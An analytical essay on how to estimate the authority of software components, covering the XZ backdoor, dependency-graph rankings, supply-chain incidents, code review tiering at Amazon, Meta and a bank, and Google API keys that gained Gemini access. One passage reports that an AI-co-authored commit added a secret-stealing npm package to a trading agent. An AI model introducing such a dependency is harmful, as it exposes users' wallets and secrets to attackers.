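Several projects have tried to identify the open-source software whose failure would do the most harm. The Linux Foundation commissioned one such census after Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014. Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, gave each package points for signs of risk:

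| Sign of risk | Points |
|---|---|
| Few contributors in the past year | 5 for none, 4 for one to three, 2 if unknown |
| Exposure to attack | 2 for direct contact with the network, 1 for often processing data from it, 1 if a local user might gain extra rights through the package |
| Past vulnerabilities | Up to 3 |
| Written in C or C++ | 2 |
| Popular among Debian users | 1 |
| No known website | 1 |

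Wheeler and Khakimov also subtracted three points from packages that contained only data. Exposure is the closest of these items to authority. They estimated it from their own knowledge of each program, without tracing which privileged programs loaded which libraries.

XZ scored 6 and appeared on row 254 of 428 in the published list, according to *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026), an essay by the developer of the package index Libraries.io. The liblzma package also scored 6 and was on row 237. A reviewer had written beside XZ's score that XZ was vital and that a vulnerability could be very serious.

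The reviewer had judged the possible harm well, but the formula added that harm to unrelated signs of neglect. XZ had five recorded contributors in the previous year, so it got no points in the most heavily weighted category. The essay argues that one exhausted person was doing the work. If the census had counted one contributor, XZ would have scored 10 and ranked above the XML library libxml2, which scored 8 in row 148. The attacker later joined XZ as a helpful contributor, which would have made the project look healthier by this measure.

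The Open Source Security Foundation's page about the census, *Census I Whitepaper*, describes xz-utils as one of the "riskiest" projects the census identified. This description is hard to reconcile with row 254. "Riskiest" may refer to a shorter list that the reviewers chose by hand, using the scores as a guide.

The census also left out sudo and polkit, two programs that let ordinary users run tasks with root privileges. Few programs on the list had more authority, and both already contained serious flaws that researchers would find years later. They were missing because of how the organisers compiled the list of candidates, so changing the formula could not have added them.

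A recent framework ranks XZ much higher, with the benefit of hindsight. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rates how attractive a project would be to someone planning a hidden attack, and tests the framework on 66 high-priority Debian packages. One part of the score counts how many of the packages that Debian labels essential depend on the project, directly or indirectly. XZ received the maximum of 1.0 for dependency exposure but 0.21 for community popularity, which reflects measures such as GitHub stars, forks and active participants.

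The researchers designed the framework with the XZ attack in mind, so its result for XZ isn't an independent test. XZ would probably have scored highly even if no SSH server had ever loaded liblzma, because dpkg, one of Debian's essential packages, uses it. The high score therefore doesn't show that the researchers had found the path to `sshd`. "Essential" means a Debian system needs the package to work properly, which is related to holding authority but isn't the same.

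### Popularity as a proxy for authority

Many rankings rely on popularity because it is easy to count. A widely used library has more chances to end up in a privileged program, so the two should be related to some extent. The usual network measures go further than a simple count of users. PageRank, which Google originally developed to rank web pages, gives a package a high score if many packages depend on it, especially packages that have high scores themselves:

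PR(*v*) = (1 − α)/*N* + α Σ PR(*u*)/*d*(*u*).

*N* is the number of items in the graph, and the sum covers every item *u* with an arrow to *v*. Each *u* divides its score equally among its *d*(*u*) outgoing arrows, and α is usually 0.85. The formula does not include the rights that any program runs with.

*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) applied such measures to Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries. Its graph started from the 5,000 libraries that others depended on most and followed connections outward for two steps. It had 1,397,519 libraries and releases and about 20.9 million arrows.

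The ten highest PageRank scores belonged to three libraries, because the study scored individual releases as well as libraries. Two of them, JUnit and Hamcrest, are tools for testing programs. Developers usually run tests before release and leave the testing libraries out of the finished product. JUnit can therefore be among the most popular Java libraries without running on the servers that hold customers' data.

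Log4j, whose 2021 flaw let strangers run code on servers, isn't in the PageRank top ten. It comes ninth by betweenness, which measures how often a package lies on the shortest path between two others. AssertJ, a library for writing tests, comes sixth, and a tool for testing with databases comes seventh. An organisation that used either measure to decide how to protect its servers would have examined testing tools before Log4j.

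Maven lets developers mark dependencies as test-only, so an analyst could improve the ranking by removing those. But testing libraries still have authority on the machines where they run. If a company's build server holds the password for publishing its software, a malicious testing library running there might be able to use that password. The authority of a testing library such as JUnit therefore depends on how carefully each company separates testing from publishing, which the library's position in the graph doesn't show.

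Measuring popularity by counting dependents also tends to understate the authority of programs at the top of the graph, such as `sshd` and sudo. Few packages depend on these programs, so they score low, although they hold the rights that make the libraries they depend on dangerous.

Even counting users can be difficult. *revisiting the 2015 open source census* describes a dashboard that showed 10,467 downloads in a year for curl, a tool for transferring data. The figure was accurate for the sources that publish download counts, but curl comes with every Linux distribution, and most of those copies never appear in the counts.

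### Centrality and known vulnerabilities

Another test of these measures is whether central packages have more security flaws. Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, examined about 4.1 million releases. About 1% had a known vulnerability of their own, while 46.8% had only vulnerabilities inherited from their dependencies. They sorted 145,174 libraries with moderate to critical vulnerabilities into four groups by number of dependents. The average number of vulnerabilities rose slightly with centrality, and the difference was statistically significant.

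With so many libraries, however, even a tiny difference can be significant. If the test covered all of them, its reported statistic (*F* = 4.26, for four groups) implies that the share of variation explained by centrality was

3*F* / (3*F* + 145,170) ≈ 0.00009,

or less than 0.01%. The comparison also combined each library's own flaws with inherited ones, so a library could look vulnerable because of what it depended on. Researchers probably examine popular libraries more closely too, which would raise the number of flaws they find. The study gives little reason to use centrality to predict flaws, and it didn't measure what an attacker could do with them.

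CAPE, a tool for deciding which known vulnerabilities to fix first, provides more direct evidence about rankings. Podder, Koscinski and Ray (*CAPE*, 2026) tested it on 30 open-source applications with 6,138 reported vulnerabilities. CAPE builds a call graph of an application and its dependencies, then checks whether any of the application's entry points can reach the vulnerable component. It found no path for 2,656 vulnerabilities (43.3%). Some of those components may still run, as earlier studies of call graphs showed, and CAPE lowers the priority of most such findings without discarding them.

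CAPE also calculates nine measures of a component's position in the graph. It uses three of them in its score and omits the other six, which Podder and colleagues say added no ranking signal beyond those three. Their own results make this less clear. Here they changed only the centrality part of the score:

| Centrality measure | Quality of the top ten | Separation of serious findings from others |
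|---|---|---|
| Impact radius (share of entry points that lead to the component) | 0.445 | 0.824 |
| Hub score | 0.774 | 0.929 |
| Authority score | 0.713 | 0.947 |
| CAPE's combination of three measures | 0.653 | 0.911 |

A perfect ranking would score 1 in both columns. A component has a high hub score if it points to many important components, and a high authority score if many hubs point to it. "Authority" here is a network term, unrelated to what a program can do. Both measures did better alone than CAPE's combination, although the authority score is one of the six measures that CAPE leaves out. Several measures seem to carry much the same information, since the authority score ranked findings almost identically to eigenvector centrality, which CAPE does use.

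Impact radius did worst, although it sounds closest to what an analyst would want to know. One reason may be that many applications have few entry points. OpenClaw, an AI agent and the researchers' main example, had only one in CAPE's graph, so a component's impact radius could only be 0 or 1, which gave no more information than the reachability check.

No security expert labelled the findings used in these comparisons. Podder and colleagues counted a finding as most serious if CAPE found both the faulty code in the installed software and a path to it. CAPE's score uses the same two facts, so the test partly compares the tool with itself, a risk they acknowledge. The results are therefore weak evidence of which components would let an attacker do the most harm, and no evidence of which would gain more rights later.

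### Connections missing from the graph

In two incidents in 2026, the important connection either didn't exist yet when an analyst might have drawn the graph or was a kind that package graphs leave out.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports on a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. In February 2026, a code change reportedly co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus model added a package named `@validate-sdk/v2` to an autonomous trading agent. The package was presented as a data validation tool, but it stole secrets and gave the attackers access to cryptocurrency wallets.

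Before that change, the graph had no arrow from the trading agent to the package. One edit gave the package access to money, and the package didn't have to become popular first. An up-to-date graph would have shown the new arrow but not the wallets, because a wallet isn't a package. The attackers also put useful-looking features in one layer of packages and the malicious code in the layer beneath, whose packages they repeatedly replaced. A developer who checked only the package they had chosen could have missed the malicious code.

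The other incident involved TanStack, a project that publishes JavaScript packages. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages through the project's own release system, as The Hacker News reported. They didn't steal a publishing password. TanStack's settings allowed publishing from anywhere in its code repository, instead of only from one approved workflow (a series of automated build steps) on one protected branch, so code that ran in another workflow could obtain temporary publishing rights.

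A package graph would show what TanStack's packages depended on, but not that code in a build workflow could publish new versions of them. An analyst would have to add workflows, accounts and trust settings to the graph to include this connection. The malicious versions carried valid records of where they had been built, because TanStack's real release system had built them.

### Forecasts that nobody has tested

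No published study appears to have tested whether these graphs and rankings can predict authority. To do so, researchers would have to take an old graph, forecast which packages would later run with more rights, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

The closest work predicts dependencies rather than authority. In *Can Network Analysis Techniques help to Predict Design Dependencies?*, Díaz-Pace, Tommasel and Godoy (2018) used the existing connections between parts of two Java projects to predict which new ones would appear in the next version. They judged from preliminary results that the approach was feasible. But they studied dependencies inside each project, and a new dependency doesn't necessarily bring new rights.

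*Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) describes a study that used falling centrality to identify JavaScript packages in decline. One example was the date library Moment.js. Two years later its developers declared it obsolete, and the number of packages that depended on it began to fall only after that. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) predicts whether the developers of central Python libraries will keep maintaining them over the next one to six months. Both forecasts could help a company choose its dependencies, but neither predicts what a package will be able to do.

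A direct test seems possible because Debian keeps old versions of its packages. Researchers could reconstruct the dependency graph for 2015, mark the programs that ran as root or accepted connections, and find the libraries that none of them used. They could then rank those libraries by popularity or another measure and check which ones a program of either kind had started using by 2020.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 such libraries had gained a privileged user, and that 80 of those 200 were in the top 1,000 of the ranking. A library in the top group would then have an 8% chance of gaining a privileged user, compared with 2% overall. The ranking would therefore be useful for deciding where to look first. Even so, 920 of the top 1,000 libraries would not have gained a privileged user, and 120 of the libraries that did would be outside the top group.

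The XZ case suggests that such forecasts would have to cover more than a library's direct connections. Freund noted that many other servers already used libsystemd, so a method that learned from existing connections might have predicted that `sshd` would use it too. That one new dependency gave `sshd`'s rights to every library that libsystemd loaded at start-up, including liblzma. An analyst who tracked only liblzma's direct connections would have missed this increase in its authority.

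## Amazon, Meta and ownership records

Inside a company, ownership metadata often records how important each program is, which team is responsible for it, and what kinds of data it handles. Dependency graphs don't record a program's importance. Reviewers can use the ownership metadata as soon as someone writes a function, before the function has any users to trace.

The simplest way to turn the records into an estimate is to give code the tier of the service that owns it. Changes to a payment service then get closer review than changes to the canteen menu. A password checker, for which Capslock would report no capabilities, gets a high tier because it belongs to the login service. The estimate should also remain useful for some time, since the payment service's code will probably still handle payments in two years. It works less well for code that other teams reuse.

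### A shared utility in a payment service

Suppose a company sorts its services into low, medium and high tiers. In January, the team that runs the canteen's menu page, a low-tier service, writes `save_text`, a utility that saves text to a file whose name the caller supplies. The staff directory, a medium-tier service, imports it in March. The high-tier payment service imports it in June to save receipts, and names each file after an order reference that the customer types. In September, the menu team edits the utility.

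The company could set the utility's tier in three ways. Under an owner rule, the utility keeps the tier of the team that owns it. Under a user rule, anyone who changes the utility first looks up the most important service that uses it, directly or through other packages:

H(*u*, *t*) = max { tier(*s*) : service *s* uses utility *u* at time *t* }.

An import rule uses the same formula, but the company recalculates the tier whenever a service imports the utility. If the tier rises, someone reviews the existing code again.

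| Event | Owner rule | User rule | Import rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the menu team writes the utility | Light review | Light review | Light review |
| March: the staff directory imports it | No new review | No new review | Medium review |
| June: the payment service imports it | No new review | No new review | Close review |
| September: the menu team edits it | Light review | Close review | Close review |

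The owner rule goes wrong twice. In June a customer gains influence over file names in the payment service, and nobody looks at the utility again. In September a menu developer could introduce a serious flaw into the payment service with a change that gets only a quick look.

The user rule triggers a review of the September edit but not of the June import. Under that rule alone, if the menu team never edited the utility again, the payment service would keep running code that had received only a light review. The import rule prompts a review in June, when the payment team can see who chooses the file names. Ubuntu's reviewers needed to ask the same question about needrestart and the scripts it scanned.

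All three rules produce the same estimate in January, and it is too low. The import rule corrects it only later, much as capcheck does for package capabilities.

It also needs triggers other than new imports. If the staff directory starts holding salaries, its tier should rise, and so should the tier of every utility it uses. Raising the tier of `save_text` also raises the tier of any packages it relies on, because they now run in the payment service too. One import could therefore send a dozen packages to close review.

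Taking the highest tier among users can fill the top tier quickly. Imagine 500 shared packages and four high-tier services that each use 150 of them, or 30%. If the services chose their packages independently, the share used by at least one of them would be

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

If all four used the same 150, the share would be 30%. A real company would probably fall somewhere in between, with many top-tier packages that only do harmless work such as formatting dates. Capslock or a taint tool could help reviewers decide which top-tier packages to read first.

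A similar rule already exists for AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a system of several agents the tier of its highest-risk agent, because a high-risk agent's effects can spread through the others. It also scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how far its actions reach and whether anyone can undo them. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s would otherwise fall in the low-risk range, with an average of about 1.17. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess a system when its capabilities, tools or deployment change, which, like the import rule, depends on someone noticing the change.

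### Finding the owner

None of these rules works if the ownership records are wrong. Facebook, now Meta, had this problem by 2020, when many millions of source files and millions of database tables each needed an owner. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) described Ownesty, the system Facebook built to suggest owners.

Ownesty collects traces of who works with what. A log might show that an engineer often administers a certain table, or a build file might name an on-call rotation, a group that takes turns responding to problems. Simple rules can often narrow the candidates to between 3 and 100. A model trained on suggestions that people previously accepted or rejected then ranks them. A person can accept or reject the new suggestion, which gives the model another training example. Ahlgren and colleagues favoured decision trees and similar models because people needed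 to understand why the system had suggested someone.

Ownership records go out of date because companies reorganise and people change jobs. Facebook had about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines and recorded about 10,000 changes of owner for them in four months. Some of these changes came from a campaign to correct the records, so the figure doesn't measure how fast records go out of date. A change of owner also doesn't necessarily change a pipeline's tier, since a pipeline that feeds the company's accounts does so whoever looks after it. But a reviewer who wants to ask about planned uses needs the name of someone who still works at the company.

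Ahlgren and colleagues' paper shows that a large company thought the task worth automating, but it gives no accuracy figure for Ownesty. It also lists dependencies as an open problem, including assets shared by several products with different owners. `save_text` is a shared asset of this kind.

A successor, *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, November 2026), does report accuracy. It describes a system of AI agents that finds the people responsible for cloud resources such as databases and network gateways, tested at a single organisation that used none of the standard owner tags. The system first learns where that organisation leaves clues, then follows them for each resource. A label on a resource might lead to a code repository, then to the people who recently changed its code, and finally to a current employee. Automated accounts never count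 as owners, so if a deployment program created the resource, the agents look for the person whose work the program was deploying.

The researchers compared it with a general coding agent that had access to the organisation's live systems but no instructions about ownership. On 100 resources, the two found these people:

| Person's connection to the resource | Confirmed people | Found by the specialised system | Found by the general agent |
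|---|---|---|---|
| Named on the resource or known to have created it | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| Works directly on it | 141 | 131 | 53 |
| Works on something around it, relies on it or has a weaker link | 40 | 20 | 29 |

Overall, the specialised system had a weighted recall of 92.1%, compared with 54.8% for the general agent. No correct list of owners existed, so Gilat and colleagues combined the two systems' suggestions and had an AI model check the evidence for each. Owners that both systems missed were not counted, so true recall may be lower.

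The last row matters most for predicting authority. In the weighted scores, someone who only relies on a resource counts a quarter as much as someone who works directly on it, and isn't counted if the resource has a confirmed explicit owner. This weighting makes sense for deciding who should fix a security problem, but the user rule depends on knowing who relies on the code, and the specialised system found fewer of the people with these weaker links than the general agent did. A company that used such a system to keep its ownership records current would still need a dependency graph to find the payment team.

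### Amazon's outages in early 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest lasted about six hours and left customers unable to check out or see prices. A briefing note for a 10 March meeting about the outages listed AI-assisted changes among the features of a "trend of incidents", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. In the same note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

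Amazon disputes much of this. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon denies requiring such a sign-off. In a statement, the company said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Both accounts of the sign-off could be true if the note described a rule that Amazon never put into effect, but the public evidence doesn't show whether that happened.

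Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers, NDTV reported from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. Amazon therefore appears to have chosen the systems by their existing importance tier, not by how much AI-written code they contained. This doesn't contradict Amazon's denial, which concerned new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

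The reported sign-off rule sorts changes by author and tool, while the reset sorts them by the harm a failure could do. A junior engineer who used an AI tool to edit the canteen menu would need a senior engineer's approval under the sign-off rule and nothing under the reset. A senior engineer who edited the checkout by hand would need two reviews under the reset but nothing under the sign-off rule.

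A change's expected cost is the probability that it causes a failure multiplied by the cost of that failure. The author and tool help estimate the probability, and the service tier helps estimate the cost of failure. In an invented example, a junior engineer's AI-assisted change fails 2% of the time and a senior engineer's change 1% of the time. If a failure costs $100 on the menu page and $1 million at the checkout, the expected cost is $2 for the junior engineer's menu change and $10,000 for the senior engineer's checkout change. Failure costs usually vary far more between services than error rates vary between engineers, so an organisation that can use only one of these rules should generally sort by service. Author and tool are more useful for ordering changes within a tier.

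The incident Amazon described shows another weakness of sorting code by the tool that produced it. The engineer took advice from an AI tool but, according to Amazon, AI-written code was not the cause, so a check for AI-generated code would have missed the problem. A rule for important systems would have applied whatever advice the engineer had taken, provided the affected system was on the list.

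### How Meta combines the two

Meta's RADAR uses both kinds of information. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that, by default, RADAR considers only the 5% of human-written changes that a risk model scores as safest. For AI-written changes that come from an approved runbook, a stored set of instructions for one type of task, it may consider the safest 50%. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and have few reverted changes.

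Ownership and purpose can override the score. A human author must belong to an on-call rotation. RADAR also leaves a change to people if it touches open-source code or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. A one-line edit to an accounting program might look trivial from the code alone, but the record of the program's purpose keeps it out of the automatic route.

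Each part of Meta can choose its own thresholds. If the threshold for a piece of code depends on which team owns it, it works like the owner rule, and a shared utility gets the level of caution that suits its authors rather than its users.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Engineers later reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too. The figures also cover only harm that has already happened, so they would not include a case like Tymshare's until the loss occurred.

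### Sorting AI-written changes at a bank

RADAR's reviewing model counts an added log entry as a sign that a change is safe. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for banks by considering the purpose of each change. Kang proposes three tiers for code written by AI agents and illustrates them with a fictional bank. The proposal extends a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy, which requires human involvement when AI is used for functions such as approving credit or transfers, to the code that governs those functions.

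An algorithm assigns the tier from four properties of the task:

| Property | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | The regulator does not require human oversight of the function | The function is "strategic", such as credit approval |
| Customer proximity | Internal | Customers use it directly |
| Reversibility | The bank can fully undo the change | The bank cannot undo it without harming customers |
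| Data sensitivity | Public | Personal |

In Tier 1, the strictest, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code and later authorises the deployment. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves only the deployment. In Tier 3, the bank deploys the code automatically, and people step in if monitoring finds a problem.

The algorithm also looks for a path through the dependency graph to a strategic function. A path of one step puts the task in Tier 1, and a longer one puts it in Tier 2. This resembles the user rule, except that importance decreases with distance. Rights don't necessarily decrease with distance. In Debian's package graph, liblzma was two steps from the SSH server but ran with all of the server's rights. For a shared utility, the check also has to find the programs that use it, because the libraries it uses don't indicate where it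 will run.

Kang argues that increasing any of the four risks can never reduce the level of oversight. The published algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because it puts anything that customers use directly in Tier 2 before it checks dependencies. For example, an internal utility one step from the credit-approval service belongs in Tier 1, but it drops to Tier 2 if customers also start using it directly. Customer use also lowers oversight when the classification is uncertain, because an uncertain task goes to Tier 1 if it is internal but stops at Tier 2 if it is customer-facing. The bank could fix both problems by running every check and keeping the strictest result.

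Kang's Tier 3 examples include a new field in an internal log and a new build pipeline for a test environment.

Putting the log field in Tier 3 is reasonable if the field contains no personal data, only staff read the log, and no program acts on the field's contents. The logging software must also treat the field as plain text, which Log4j did not. Later reuse could break any of these conditions. For example, the field might hold the name of the screen where an error occurred. A year later, the fraud team might write a program that reads the log and blocks accounts with too many errors on the login screen. A mistake in the field could then lock customers out, even though the code that writes the field hasn't changed.

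A change can also become harder to reverse. At first, undoing the original change removes one line of code and does no harm. Once the fraud program depends on the field, removing it could break the program. If another developer starts putting customers' names in the field, undoing that later change won't delete copies of the names already in backups.

The test pipeline is a reasonable Tier 3 task as long as it has no passwords or keys for real systems and nothing it builds reaches customers. Its authority could grow if an administrator gave it a key to the production database so that tests could use realistic data, or if a team in a hurry released a program the pipeline had built. It could also gain publishing rights through a broad trust setting, as another build workflow did at TanStack. A reviewer should check which keys the pipeline can read and where its output goes, because calling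 it a test pipeline doesn't ensure that either condition holds.

Kang's proposal provides for some of these changes. It requires the bank to raise a task's tier immediately if the task's scope expands or a strategic function starts to depend on it. This requirement is similar to the import rule, but it would cover the fraud program only if the bank's dependency records included programs that read logs. Most package graphs don't include them, because a program can read a log without importing the code that wrote it.

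Lowering a tier takes longer. The bank needs at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from its compliance staff. Twenty clean deployments are limited evidence. If deployments were independent, that record would be compatible with a true problem rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The record also covers only past uses, so it can't show whether a more important service will adopt the code next month.

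The scheme depends on a register of which functions are strategic. Kang lists an outdated register as a threat and recommends reviewing it every quarter, which could leave an error in place for up to three months. Kang acknowledges that the algorithm can fail when the records are wrong but the system assigns them high confidence. No bank had tested the proposal. Kang estimates that agents would keep about 91% of their speed, assuming, among other things, that 70% of tasks would fall into Tier 3. Nobody has measured how many Tier 3 tasks later become important.

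### Purpose, plans and unknown users

Ownership records can contain facts that no analysis of the code could find, such as the code's purpose and planned use. The same few lines of arithmetic may set a loan's interest rate or a game's score. If the payment team had already planned in January to adopt `save_text`, and the company's records had included that plan, the first reviewer could have known to treat `save_text` as high-tier code. Such an entry would improve the original estimate, whereas the import rule only corrects it later.

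Companies could collect this information with little effort by asking the author of a shared utility who they expect to use it. The answer would sometimes be wrong, since plans change and other teams find unplanned uses, but later reviewers could still compare it with the actual list of users. If the author wrote "internal web pages only", an import by the payment service would warrant another review.

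Open-source projects rarely have such records. GitHub lets a project add a CODEOWNERS file that names the people responsible for particular files, and it automatically asks them to review changes. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found the file in only 675 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of the 645 valid files, 244 contained a single rule that assigned everything in the project to the same owners, so they don't show which parts matter most.

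The named owners often took no part in reviewing changes. Lulla and colleagues looked at one recent change to an owned file in each of 162 projects, and found that an owner had reviewed, approved or merged about 40% of these changes. Of the individual owners they identified, 79% were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. A project may want someone other than the main author to approve changes, so this isn't necessarily a fault. A CODEOWNERS file lists people and file paths but doesn't record how important the programs that use the code are.

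Even perfect records of this kind would not make the three rules work for open-source code. The owner rule needs a service with a tier, and a volunteer who maintains a compression library may not run any service. The user rule needs a full list of users, which the maintainer of a public library doesn't have. The import rule needs someone to notice each new import, and nobody told ScanDeps's author to reconsider the library when needrestart adopted it. A maintainer would probably be right to assume that any popular library has at least one important user, but that assumption would put every popular library in the top tier and wouldn't help classify an obscure one that a privileged program might later adopt.

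A company can still assign a tier to its own copy of an open-source library, because the company knows which of its services use the library. Two companies could both be right to assign different tiers to identical code if, for example, one uses it to shrink pictures on a menu page and the other uses it to unpack files sent to its payment system. The volunteer who reviews the library's next change doesn't see either company's records.

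## Google Maps keys that gained access to Gemini

A company can know every program that uses its code and still miss a change in authority, because some changes involve no code. For example, web pages that showed a Google map contained a key for Google's services. Any visitor could read the key, which was harmless when a developer published it. When someone at the developer's company later turned on Gemini, Google's AI service, the published key began to work for Gemini too, even though nobody had edited the page or the key.

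### How a public key became a password

When a website shows a Google map, the visitor's browser sends an API key with its requests to Google, so the key has to be in the page. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program can make to another. The key is a string that starts with `AIza`, and it identifies a Google Cloud project, which groups the services a company uses and the charges for them.

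Google told developers that it was safe to put Maps keys in web pages. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reports that the security checklist for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, said API keys were not secrets. Google also instructed developers using Maps to paste the key into the page. The advice was reasonable at the time, because a stranger who copied a Maps key could usually do little more than load maps at the owner's expense.

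Google gave the opposite advice about Gemini. An early guide, *Get a Gemini API key*, told developers to keep the key secure, and Google now compares it to a password. Someone with a working key can read files the project's owner has uploaded to Gemini and make requests the owner pays for. But Gemini accepted the same type of key as Maps, so the same key could be a public label for Maps and a password for Gemini.

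Two settings determined which services a key could call. A company enables services for a whole project, and it can also restrict each key to a list of services. Let S(*t*) be the services enabled in the project at time *t*, and R(*k*) the list for key *k*. Then

- a restricted key can call R(*k*) ∩ S(*t*), the services that are both on its list and enabled;
- an unrestricted key can call S(*t*), every service that is enabled.

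A key restricted to Maps can call only Maps unless someone changes its list of allowed services, but an unrestricted key gains access to each new service enabled in the project. Leon reports that new keys in Google Cloud were unrestricted by default, although the page for creating them showed a warning about unauthorised use.

Suppose a shop put an unrestricted Maps key on its contact page in 2022, and a developer enabled Gemini in the same project in 2025 to build an internal prototype. From then on, a stranger could copy the key from the page and use it to read the prototype's files. Google didn't tell the shop that the key had gained this access.

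Leon argues that this order of events makes the problem a privilege escalation (a gain of rights that someone should not have) and not a mistake in the customer's settings. The shop could be blamed because it accepted an unrestricted key and its own employee enabled Gemini, but the first developer had followed Google's instructions and the second had no reason to think about a map. As with Hardy's compiler, correct work became dangerous when someone else changed the rights attached to it.

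A visitor to the shop's page can copy the key and use it from any computer, so removing the page wouldn't end the access. The shop would have to restrict or disable the key.

### What the scan counted

Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched the November 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a project that collects public web pages. In about 700 TiB of data, the company found 2,863 live keys that could call Gemini, including keys belonging to large financial institutions, security companies and Google. The researchers checked the keys by requesting Gemini's list of available models, according to Willison (2026).

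One of Google's keys was on the public website of a Google product. Copies of the page in the Internet Archive showed the key had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Nothing on the page used an AI service.

The true number of such keys was probably higher than 2,863, because Common Crawl doesn't collect every public page or cover phone apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security company Quokka examined 250,000 Android apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys, with at least one key in 39.5% of the apps. That count covers all Google keys, whether or not they could call Gemini, so it isn't directly comparable to Truffle Security's 2,863.

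Truffle Security's count also doesn't show how likely a public key was to gain access to Gemini, because Leon doesn't report how many live Google keys the archive contained. The share that could call Gemini would be about 10% if there were 30,000 live keys, but only about 0.1% if there were 3 million.

It also doesn't show how many of the keys were harmless at first. Leon describes them as keys that developers originally published for services such as Maps, but gives a dated history for only one. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) describes another way for such keys to become public. When someone asks an AI coding tool to add an AI feature to a website, the quickest way is often to call Gemini directly from the visitor's browser, which puts a Gemini key in the page. That key is dangerous from the start, and an ordinary code review could catch it.

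The evidence of harm comes mainly from people who said they were victims. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) cites a Reddit user who normally spent $180 a month and reported that a stolen key had led to $82,314.44 in charges on 11 and 12 February 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds reports of a $1 million bill and a $10,000 bill. These accounts suggest that a stolen key can quickly lead to large charges, but they don't establish where the thieves found the keys or whether the keys had once been harmless.

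### Excess rights and growing rights

Giving a program more rights than it needs is common on other cloud platforms too. In Filieri and colleagues' test of ten small applications on AWS, ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many actions as the applications needed. Those applications can't represent the whole industry, but the size of the gap suggests that a convenient default can leave a lot of unused access in place.

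Filieri and colleagues measured excess rights at one moment. The Maps keys involve drift, in which something's rights change over time although the thing itself stays the same. If Maps is the only service enabled in the project at first, an unrestricted key might have no excess rights on its first day but have many a few years later. Truffle Security and Quokka each looked at keys only once, so neither measured drift.

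Google is better placed than outsiders to count the keys that have gained access without anyone changing them. For each key more than a year old, it could compare the services the key could call on its first day with those it can call now. An outsider who tests a key today can't tell when the project's owner enabled each service.

Measuring which rights a program uses can also be difficult. Google's newer Gemini keys work through service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. Google notes that its usage metrics for service accounts don't include requests made with these keys, so a company that relied on those metrics to find unused access could wrongly conclude that an active account was idle.

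### Google's response

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. In one sense this was correct. Google's rules allowed an unrestricted key to call every enabled service, so a test of its systems against those rules would have found no fault.

On 1 December, the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites. Google reclassified the report as a bug the next day and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini, and on 13 January 2026 it classified the problem as a privilege escalation.

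Google then changed which keys Gemini accepts:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Gemini blocks unrestricted keys that nobody has used for a long time |
| 28 May | Google AI Studio, the website where developers create Gemini keys, starts issuing only "auth keys", which work through a service account and can call only Gemini by default |
| 19 June | Gemini refuses all unrestricted keys |
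| September (planned) | Gemini refuses all standard keys, the older type, even if they are restricted |

Google confirmed the June change in a forum announcement, but it seems to have postponed or dropped the wider ban planned for September, although the evidence is indirect. In early September, Google was still telling developers to switch to auth keys before that month's deadline. A 26 September entry in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's documentation, records that Google had removed this notice. On 29 November, Abbi Labs summarised Google's documentation as saying that Gemini rejects unrestricted standard keys, and advised developers whose requests failed to restrict their keys or create new ones.

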